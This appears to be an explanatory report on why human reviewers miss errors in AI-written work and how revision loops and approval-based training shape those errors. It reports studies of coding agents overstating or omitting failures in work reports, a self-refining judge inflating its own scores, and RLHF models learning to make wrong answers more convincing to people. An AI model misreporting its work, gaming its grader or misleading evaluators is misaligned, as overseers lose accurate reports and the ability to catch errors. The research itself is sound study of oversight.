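Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe (2007) gave 115 people three online search tasks each to study why people stop searching for information. The participants used several stopping rules, depending on the task. They were gathering information, not looking for errors, but a reviewer could use similar rules. The table applies four of these rules to the memo.

| Rule | The officer stops when | Errors likely to remain |
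|---|---|---|
| Mental list | They have checked the spelling, length, tone and recommendation | Anything not on the list, such as the invented evaluation |
| Single criterion | The recommendation is the one they wanted | Any error that leaves the recommendation unchanged |
| Nothing new | Another reading brings no new objections | Errors they would never notice, such as the figure of 40,000 |
| Enough evidence | Several claims have turned out to be right | Errors in the claims they didn't check, and bad inferences from true ones |

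People often seem to judge AI-written code only by whether it works when they run it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified researchers' accounts of how they check such code. In 53% of the accounts they ran the code, while 19% mentioned reading it and 3% mentioned a set of tests. Running the code is a sensible first check, but it can miss defects that cause no visible failure.

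*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, describes faults that a working demonstration did not reveal, including outdated software packages and a fix that silently disabled the checks on users' input. Only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught them. One participant had meant to review the code carefully but decided against it because of a confidently worded summary.

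Reviewers who set aside time in advance don't stop checking just because the draft looks clean at first. They may also be more careful in general, so the study can't show how much the habit itself helps.

Some people don't check AI output at all. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. That share includes people who check rarely, and people may overstate how often they check.

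### Finding one fault and missing the next

Radiologists have long worried that finding one abnormality on an X-ray makes them more likely to miss a second. They call this satisfaction of search, because the first find seems to satisfy the urge to look. In 1990, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added artificial lung nodules to chest X-rays and found that radiologists became less accurate at detecting the other abnormalities on the same images.

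Berbaum's group repeated the experiment with digital images in 2015. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays showed some other abnormality. This time, the nodule didn't make the radiologists worse at telling which X-rays had the other abnormality, but it made them more reluctant to report it. They spent about as long on the images with the nodule as without it, so early stopping doesn't explain the reluctance.

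Earlier eye-tracking studies by the same group had also found more than one cause. On chest X-rays, radiologists had usually looked at the abnormalities they failed to report. In abdominal examinations with a contrast agent, which makes some organs stand out, they neglected the parts of the image without the agent. So finding one error can apparently make a reviewer less likely to inspect the next one, recognise it or object to it.

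In 2010, Mathias Fleck, Ehsan Samei and Stephen Mitroff reported a similar effect in people with no medical training, using ten experiments with simple shapes. The effect depended on time pressure and on how common each kind of target was. It appeared when people expected the harder kind to be rare, and a reviewer might also expect invented sources to be rare.

The officer's case differs from the radiologist's because the reviser removes the errors the officer finds. Matthew Cain and Mitroff tested a similar situation in 2013 and found that people were better at finding a second target if the first one disappeared from the screen. Replacing the first target with an ordinary distractor did not help. They concluded that remembering the first target uses up some of the memory people need for the rest of the search.

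This suggests that satisfaction of search is a greater danger within a single reading than between rounds. An officer who spots "ridreship" in the first line may read the next sentence less well while composing a comment about it. In the new version, the misspelling is gone, so the officer no longer has to keep it in mind.

A reviewer who has just had three faults fixed may feel that the job is done, but there is little direct evidence that this feeling makes them miss more faults. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The first three figures were all wrong for some participants and all right for others, which made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the next seven. However, each figure came from a different table, and nobody told participants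 which figures were wrong or fixed any of them during the task.

Participants in the silent-defect experiment did best on a hidden defect right after a visible failure, which hints that finding an error can make a reviewer suspicious as well as satisfied.

### Reading the same draft again

As revision removes the visible errors, the reviewer finds fewer per page, and people are worse at finding rare things. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, because they had learned to give up sooner.

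Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that people missed many rare targets in visual search because they had got used to pressing the "no" key. When people could correct their last answer, most of the effect of rarity disappeared. Reviewers are less likely to make this kind of mistake when they have to write a reply. But a reviewer who finds no errors on three pages in a row may well read the fourth faster.

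Each round also makes the draft more familiar. Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton (1993) found that students missed more errors when proofreading their own essays than when proofreading other people's. Writers know what a sentence is going to say, so they can read it without taking in every word.

However, having read a text before can help a reviewer who, like the officer, didn't write it. In experiments from the 1980s, Betty Ann Levy found that people caught misprints faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. They may have needed less effort to follow the meaning, so they could pay more attention to the spelling.

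The officer is somewhere between these two cases. After three rounds, they have chosen the memo's order, its tone and the length of its first sentence, so the memo is partly their own. But both lines of research are mostly about wording errors. Rereading might help the officer find another misspelling like "ridreship", but not the wrong population figure.

### Fatigue

Checking AI work can be tiring even when the AI makes the task easier. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people do three programming tasks with and without an AI assistant. The assistant reduced their workload, and they finished faster with more correct programs.

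In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next. To find out why, they measured how much checking and repair each person had to do, based on signs such as failed runs, rewritten code and long pauses. This measure accounted for part of the rise. The experiment took place mostly in a single session, so it doesn't show what happens to someone who reviews AI work every day.

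*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found a higher workload from the start when people used AI to help them understand existing code. Participants still had to understand the program, and they also had to compare the AI's explanation with their own. The extra workload was about the same for short and long programs, and it also affected people who knew the programming language well. The two results may differ because an assistant that writes code takes over more of the work than one that explains it.

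Neither result shows that tired reviewers miss more errors, but developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that a heavier review workload led to fatigue and to shallow or missed reviews.

Time spent is only a rough sign of care. People who missed a silent defect spent about half as long on the task as those who fixed it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, however, participants averaged 55 seconds per figure whether they judged it correctly or not. They caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions printed on the same screen. More time would probably not help someone who has misunderstood the definition.

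### The cost of another round

A reviewer can also notice a fault and leave it uncorrected. In *OmniScribble*, Trinh, To and Le (2026) tested a tool that turns sketches into animations. The AI proposes which lines belong to which object, then how each object should move. The user approves each proposal, repairs it or asks for a new one. Eight people accepted 27 of 32 proposals immediately.

In interviews, some participants said they had accepted imperfect results because further refinement was not worth the wait. Some expected a later stage of the program to smooth out small flaws. A new proposal could also spoil parts that were already good. Proposals for movement took a median of 37 seconds when people accepted them immediately and 93 seconds when they didn't. The study had only eight users, so it is better evidence of why people settle for imperfect results than of how often they do it.

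Even a little extra work can discourage reviewers from objecting. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants made fewer corrections and missed more of the AI's errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% without the requirement). Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

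In an approval loop, the officer can object with little effort by writing "this number looks wrong" and leaving the rest to the AI. But the officer then has to read the result, and an error found late can take a lot of work to repair. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied agents that carry out long tasks, such as booking a trip. When users found an error at the end, they had to trace it back to the step where it began, correct it and have the agent redo everything that followed.

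Checking every step avoids this but is tedious. One participant said, "I'd rather do it myself". As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues calculated how to space the checks to minimize the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with this schedule than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Earlier checks should also give people less reason to tolerate an error they find, since less work depends on it.

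A reviewer can reasonably stop while many errors remain. Suppose each further round on the thirty-error draft takes 15 minutes, and the reviewer values finding an error at 10 minutes of their time. After three rounds, the next would find 1.6 errors on average, which is worth 16 minutes, so the reviewer continues. After four rounds, the next would find only 1.2, which is worth 12 minutes, so the reviewer stops with an average of 13.6 errors left.

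Now suppose that each error would waste an hour of readers' time. If the reviewer takes that into account, it makes sense to continue for 14 rounds. Eight errors still remain after that, nearly all of the hardest kind. By that point, the reviewer would do better to spend the 15 minutes on a different kind of check, such as looking up the references.

A real reviewer doesn't know these numbers, and can only guess what another look would find from what the last few found.

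### A company that doubled its output

Reviewers also have to divide their attention among all the work they are sent. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 78% of respondents said they have had more proposed code changes to review since AI-written ones became common.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to complete twice as many code changes each. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

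| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have had a fixed amount of attention for careful reviews and approved the rest more quickly. The AI tools may also have already pointed out the problems that reviewers used to mention.

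Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written changes less thoroughly than others. AI-written changes received about 9% more comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and were just as likely to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes in public AI projects, and that the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors were responsible for it.

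If lighter review had let many more serious errors through, the company would probably have reversed more of its changes later. Instead, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have made up for its loss.

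The evidence is weaker for errors that are hard to see. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is difficult to maintain, and that a growing number of changes can lower the share that are reversed. A team also reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the count leaves out defects that neither the reviewer nor the users notice.

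## What the AI changes when it answers an objection

The transport officer's objection improves the memo only if the next revision deals with it. The survival formula represents this step with a single repair probability, r, as if a revision either removed an error or left it unchanged. Real revisions can have other effects, some of which make the error harder to find in the next round.

### Five results of one objection

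Suppose the memo says that the 2021 ministry evaluation found a 12% rise in youth ridership. This time the officer looks up the reference and writes, "I can't find this evaluation." The table shows how the AI might revise the memo in response.

| Result | What the officer gets | Effect in the survival model |
|---|---|---|
| The AI repairs the fault | A real study of free fares, with the figure that study reports | A success for r |
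| The AI removes the visible sign | "Studies show a 12% rise", with no reference | A failed repair, and d falls because the officer has nothing to look up |
| The AI deletes the passage or makes it vague | "Other places report good results" | The false figure has gone, but any useful information lost with it adds to v |
| The AI talks the officer out of it | The same sentence, and a reply that the ministry published the evaluation only on paper | A failed repair, and d falls to about 0 |
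| Something else breaks | A correct sentence, but the other references now have the wrong numbers | A success for r that also adds to v |

Deleting an unsupported claim is often the right response to an objection. But if the officer had questioned a true statement, deleting it would have left the council without a fact it needed. Accepting a wrong objection, as with the population figure, can do even more harm. In a case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an agent responded to a complaint about lost log data by sending the logs back to a server address that the provider had already shut down.

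The second and fourth results matter most for the mix of errors. In the original formula, an error that survives a failed repair is as visible as before, so the reviewer can object again. But if the revision hides the error, the reviewer may not object a second time.

Suppose two revisers work on the ten easiest errors in the thirty-error draft, with d = 0.6. The first repairs 90% of the errors the reviewer raises and permanently hides the other 10%, while the second repairs half and leaves the rest visible. After four rounds the first reviser does better, with 1.2 errors left on average against 2.4. After ten rounds it does worse, with 1.0 left against 0.3, and further rounds won't help it because the reviewer can no longer see the errors that remain. In general, if a revision repairs an error with probability r and hides it with probability h, a share h/(r + h) of the errors the reviewer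 can see will end up hidden, however long the loop runs.

### Faults the reviewer names and faults they don't

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a revision depends on the objection it answers. The study gave 34 models 1,000 tasks in 11 fields, including law exam essays and mathematics problems. Each task had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements. A model wrote an answer and could revise it up to four times, and GPT-4.1 marked every version against the checklist. In one condition the model got no feedback, and in another it was told which requirements it had failed.

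The table shows the average percentage of requirements met.

| Model | First answer | Four revisions, no feedback | One revision, full feedback | Four revisions, full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5 | 71.4 | 94.7 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 70.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.0 | 29.1 | 83.4 | 85.2 |

The first revision with full feedback gives a rough value for r. Claude Opus 4.1 failed 35.5% of the requirements before the revision and 3.4% after it, so it repaired about 90% of its failures, net of any new ones. The same calculation gives 81% for Gemini and 37% for GPT-5. GPT-5's figure may be low partly because the test limited each model's output, including its reasoning.

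Without feedback, four revisions changed almost nothing for Claude, and made Gemini and Llama slightly worse.

An approval loop usually falls between these two conditions, because the reviewer notices some faults and misses others. Lee and colleagues imitated this by giving feedback on only half of each checklist. The models handled the requirements covered by the feedback well but still struggled with the rest. So an officer who complains about one invented reference shouldn't assume that the AI has also checked the others.

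The models could often repair a fault once they had the marker's requirements. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini the whole checklist, with no advice on how to meet it, the share of its final answers that met every requirement rose from 31% to 76%. Llama's share rose from 5% to 48%. An officer could get some of this benefit by writing down the requirements before the first draft, including the yearly cost the councillors need.

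This also limits what we can learn from the experiment about factual errors. Many of the unmet requirements were probably things a reasonable writer wouldn't have guessed, whereas an invented source is wrong by anybody's standard, so a model might find more such errors without help.

The value of 90% for r is probably too high as well. The model got a checklist of exactly what was missing, while real reviewers often write comments like "this section feels weak". GPT-4.1 also supplied the feedback and marked the revisions, so a revision that satisfied it without fixing the problem still counted as a repair. It agreed with human experts on 90% of a sample of its verdicts, so some of the repairs it counted may not have been real.

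Details that nobody questions also tend to survive when agents pass work to each other. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) describes an experiment that put a wrong name into a message halfway along a chain of agents. The name survived three more hand-offs in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the message format, and correct names survived about as often. Nothing else in the messages could have revealed the mistake, and the same is true of the memo's figure of 40,000.

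The survival formula assumes that a revision never removes an error the reviewer didn't mention, and these results suggest that this is roughly right. The mix of surviving errors depends heavily on this assumption. If each revision also removed 5% of the errors nobody had mentioned, the number of errors of the hardest kind in the thirty-error draft would fall from 10 to 4.9 after ten rounds, instead of to 8.2.

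### Reports that leave out the failure

Suppose the officer asks the AI to check the number of under-18s against the population register, but the register's website is down. If the AI reports this, the officer can ring the register's office. If it replies "I've reviewed the figures", the 40,000 stays in the draft, and the officer has less reason to look it up than before.

Current models sometimes omit such obstacles. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the behaviour can be at least partly corrected without retraining.

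Some early testers of GPT-6.2 also complained that it ended tasks too soon, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI believes some of them missed last-minute improvements.

Logs of real programming work give a better estimate of how often reports are wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions against the agents' own records. Of these reports, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 13% contained three or more. Some such claims would do little harm. For example, one agent in their wider collection of cases said a to-do list had 14 items when it had 10.

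Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. For example, a user reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist before the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its routine threw away every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment.

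In another case, the agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent said the plugin should start normally, but the plugin froze as soon as the user tried it. Both agents had done real work, and the second had also run a real test, so a reviewer looking for signs of effort would have found plenty.

After the challenge, fixing each of these failed repairs took an average of 4.3 more turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. The medians were lower, at 3 turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. These figures cover only the cases in which users noticed something.

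The evidence that contradicts a report is often in the agent's records. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the records and asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of the ones human annotators had identified. It caught 87% when it was also given a procedure based on the known kinds of misreporting.

Hidden failures can also make AI agents less accurate. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared single AI agents that searched the web themselves with agents that could delegate the search to another agent. When a website refused access, the single agents saw the error and could try another source, and they answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly. With delegation, the agent writing the answer saw only the searcher's final response, and accuracy on affected questions was 52 to 54%. The missing error messages may explain only part of that gap, since delegation may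 have hurt accuracy in other ways. An officer who reads only the AI's summary of a revision also can't see what failed along the way.

### Damage to the rest of the document

A revision can do what the reviewer asked and still damage something else. The security experiments showed this for a quality that the requests didn't mention, but revisions can also damage ordinary content or the file itself. A Word document is a compressed folder of smaller files, and some agents edit those files directly. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes edits that looked correct where the agent made them but broke references elsewhere. Word could then fail to open the document or silently discard the changes.

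Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of damage on a large scale. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They paired each edit with its inverse so that no one had to write a correct version of every edited document to compare with the model's.

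For example, one pair of instructions has the model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by expense type, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference in content is damage. Ten such pairs in a row make 20 interactions, each in a fresh session.

A separate program for each field compares the content of the two versions and ignores harmless differences. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg has no effect. The table shows the average scores for four of the 19 models. A score of 100 means the document came back intact.

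| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The first three were the best in the test and lost an average of 25% of the content. The average across all 19 models was 50%.

Python programs were the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved them almost perfectly. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response to discussion of the original paper, reports an average loss below 1% for Python. Much of the evidence about approval loops comes from programming, so a new-error rate v measured on code could be far too low for a budget or a report.

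About 80% of the damage came from individual pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. By the end, 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such drop. GPT-5.4 lost an average of about 1.7% of the remaining content per interaction over the 20 interactions, but most revisions do little harm and an occasional one does a lot. Three clean revisions therefore give a reviewer only limited evidence about the fourth.

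When weaker models damaged a text, they mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept the content but introduced errors. A missing section is easier to notice than an altered number, so better models may do damage less often but in ways that are harder to detect.

The 25% may not hold for an ordinary approval loop. No person reviewed the document between steps, so nobody could object when half the accounts disappeared. Most of the edits also reorganised the document, which was harder for the models than making small local changes. In the memo, moving the recommendation to the top is therefore riskier than correcting "ridreship".

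Document length also made a large difference. After four interactions, GPT-5.4 still scored 96.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words, close to the length of a one-page memo), but 86.4 on documents ten times as long.

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out the changed files in full. When Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the final scores fell by an average of 6 points. Tools can let a model change one line and leave the rest alone, but these models mostly still wrote out the files themselves. Microsoft stresses that the set-up was simple, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with their own checks and with tools made for a particular kind of document.

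The models in the test are also no longer the newest. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4 in 16 months, so current models probably do less damage.

Other conditions in the experiment were easier than in real work. Every instruction was clear and complete, while real users often change their minds or leave things out. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 and was still declining.

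Revision can also make a draft worse when there is no objection to answer. In RefineBench, Lee and colleagues tracked which checklist requirements DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, met as it revised its answers without feedback. In the second revision, out of every 100 requirements, it newly met 8 but stopped meeting 19 that it had met before. Asking a model to "have another look and improve it" can therefore be worse than not asking, at least if the model is weak at revising.

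### When the writer is also the judge

A model can raise the objections as well as answer them. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, the best-known early warning about this arrangement, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both judge and author for 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and gave advice, and the author rewrote it. People with a background in the humanities then scored the versions by the same criteria, each seeing only one version of any essay.

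The judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. This is reward hacking, because the judge's scores went up without a matching improvement in the essays. In the survival model, this means the judge credits the author with more repairs than were made, so any value of r based on the judge's scores is too high.

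Even in this loop, revision fixed the easily visible faults first. Both the people and the judge scored grammar and punctuation as continuing to improve. But the people saw ideas, detail and style either stop improving after the first revision or get worse.

Pan and colleagues also found evidence that sharing the conversation history may have made the judge too generous. GPT-3.5's scores stayed close to the human ones when it scored a single essay without seeing the earlier conversation, but were too high when it had followed the same exchange as the author. When author and judge saw different numbers of earlier versions, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant.

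GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem. Its scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, and the sample of 23 essays is small.

Later experiments, such as Reux and colleagues' work with diagrams, have mostly measured false acceptance rather than the gap in scores from round to round. In RefineBench, models working without feedback could decide when to stop. They stopped on average around the third or fourth turn, although even the best model met every requirement in fewer than a third of its answers.

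Pan's results suggest starting a fresh conversation for the judge, which takes little effort and is probably worth doing. But the judge still tends to miss the errors the writer misses, as Jin and colleagues' test with medical images showed.

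## What happens when models are trained on approval

The loops described so far don't change the AI system. When the officer approves the memo, its remaining errors stay in that memo, and the same system writes the next one. RLHF changes the system by making it more likely to produce answers like the ones people approved. Selection for approval then shapes every first draft the model writes, rather than only the draft under review.

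### How approval changes the mix of answers

A language model doesn't have one fixed answer to a question. It gives each possible answer a probability and picks one at random, and training on approval shifts probability towards the answers that score well. If nothing limits this, the model can drift into odd text that happens to get a high score, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. Training then tries to maximise

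average approval − b × KL divergence,

where b sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best mix, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. The gain from adding probability to an answer is its approval minus b times the logarithm of new probability over old, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer. This gain must therefore be equal for all answers, which gives

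new probability = old probability × exp(approval/b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting model as a prior belief and the approval as evidence that updates it. The formula is the same whether the score comes from people or from an automatic test, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

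Suppose a model's answers to a question are right 70% of the time, visibly wrong 25% of the time and convincingly wrong 5% of the time. People approve 90% of both the right and the convincingly wrong answers, but 20% of the visibly wrong ones. The table shows the mix of answers after training with a strong, medium and weak penalty.

| Answer | Approval | Before | b = 0.5 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
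| Right | 0.9 | 70% | 86.2% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Visibly wrong | 0.2 | 25% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| Convincingly wrong | 0.9 | 5% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Convincing errors as a share of all errors | | 17% | 45% | 87% | 99.5% |

With b = 0.2, training cuts the error rate from 30% to under 8%. But 87% of the remaining errors are convincing ones, which have become slightly more common because they gain some of the probability that visible errors lose. The ratio of right answers to convincingly wrong ones is 14 to 1 in every column, and training can't change it unless one kind gets more approval than the other.

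After the model was trained, people accepted 81% of the wrong answers they saw, up from 32%. But the model also made fewer errors overall, so the number of wrong answers approved fell from 9.5 to 6.1 in every hundred answers. A rise in false acceptance is therefore a problem only if accuracy hasn't risen enough to offset it.

The formula resembles the survival formula for an approval loop. If people approve every right answer and catch an error with probability d, training multiplies the odds of the error against a right answer by exp(−d/b). In a loop with perfect repair, an error survives n rounds with probability (1 − d)^n, which is close to exp(−dn) when d is small. So 1/b corresponds to the number of rounds, and training with b = 0.2 filters hard-to-see errors about as strongly as five rounds with the same reviewer.

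### Hard questions and small advantages

The formula applies to each question separately, so the result can be much worse for questions the model can't answer. Suppose all its answers to a hard question are wrong, and 80% are visibly wrong while 20% are convincing. After training with b = 0.2, 89% of its answers are convincing but wrong. Average approval rises from 34% to 82%, while accuracy stays at zero.

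A small advantage for the convincing errors also matters, especially when the penalty is weak. In the first example, suppose people approve 95% of the convincingly wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. With b = 0.2, accuracy still reaches 91%. With b = 0.05 it is 84%, and with b = 0.02 it is 53%, which is worse than before training. The same approval data can therefore raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on how strong the penalty is.

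Wrong answers could have such an advantage because a right answer may need an awkward qualification that a wrong one can leave out. Raters may also share a false belief, as the officer does about the number of under-18s, and mark down the right answer. This is one way human ratings can produce sycophancy.

### An experiment with people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes people worse at judging its answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Both tasks had known right answers.

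The team recruited 35 experienced readers and gave them three minutes per answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

Wen and colleagues trained the models with automated rewards, not these people's verdicts. For the reading task, they used two reward models: one trained on human verdicts on similar arguments, and one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they first observed that people checking programs wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

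| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong verdicts | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, though it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Their measure is therefore close to the hard question above, where approval can rise a lot without any gain in accuracy.

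Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

The errors that remained after training were harder for people to catch. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a person wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a person's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the program written after training passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the one written before training, but people found the earlier program easy to reject. It put its main check in a separate, named function, where the mistake was plain to see. The later program used nested loops that were hard to follow, so people relied on testing instead.

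The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In the reading task, its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more believable. One argument included made-up figures for how much free access to research would add to national economies, and the reader cited them as a reason to agree.

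Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on these errors.

### What was wrong with the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results. They had planned to build on the experiment, but became suspicious when their trained models answered about 98% of the reading questions with the same letter, either A or B.

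The cause seemed to be that the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average story's length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that about 88% no longer contained enough to settle the question, so the model in training could usually only guess.

The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones only by how the argument sounded. In the formula's terms, this setup gave right and convincingly wrong answers the same approval, and the missing text made most questions hard. Under those conditions, a model can raise its score only by becoming more persuasive.

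Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story, which required a newer model that could handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no gain.

They also ran the new model and prompts with the stories still cut. Accuracy stayed near chance but, unlike in the original, didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the original model failed to improve, but some of its other behaviour, such as the fall in accuracy, may have depended on the particular model or prompts.

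Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study with the corrected model, so nobody knows how often people would accept its remaining errors. The first example shows that this rate could rise even when accuracy improves. The researchers also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it lacked the same information.

They did not retrain on programming either, but they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit could push a model towards dense code that people find hard to read, which would explain part of the programming result.

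In their reply, Wen's team said the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They argued that a person with only a few minutes can't check a long article, so a reward model that isn't given the story imitates a rater who lacks time. They added that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that they had never instructed the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for it. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither the cut stories nor the reward model's missing text, and that a developer who found such faults in a real training system would fix them.

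The reply is reasonable if the experiment is meant to show what happens when the rater can't judge correctness. But the paper presented its set-up as standard RLHF, and the reading result is now weak evidence about standard RLHF, because a rater with three minutes and the whole story can still check a quotation, which the reward model could not do.

The human measurements are still valid, because people did accept more of these models' wrong answers. The programming result is also more reliable than the reading one. Its reward was deliberately weak, but it resembled how people had checked programs, and it matched their verdicts almost as well as two people matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often. This suggests that the weak reward caused most of the damage, though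 it would be worth repeating the programming experiment without the length limits.

### When a test accepts wrong programs

Two later experiments help explain when a flawed check ruins training and when it does little harm. Both used automatic checks, so the true error rate was easier to measure.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two groups of small models on simple programming tasks. One group earned its reward by passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a different set of about 105 per task. Some wrong programs always passed the original tests.

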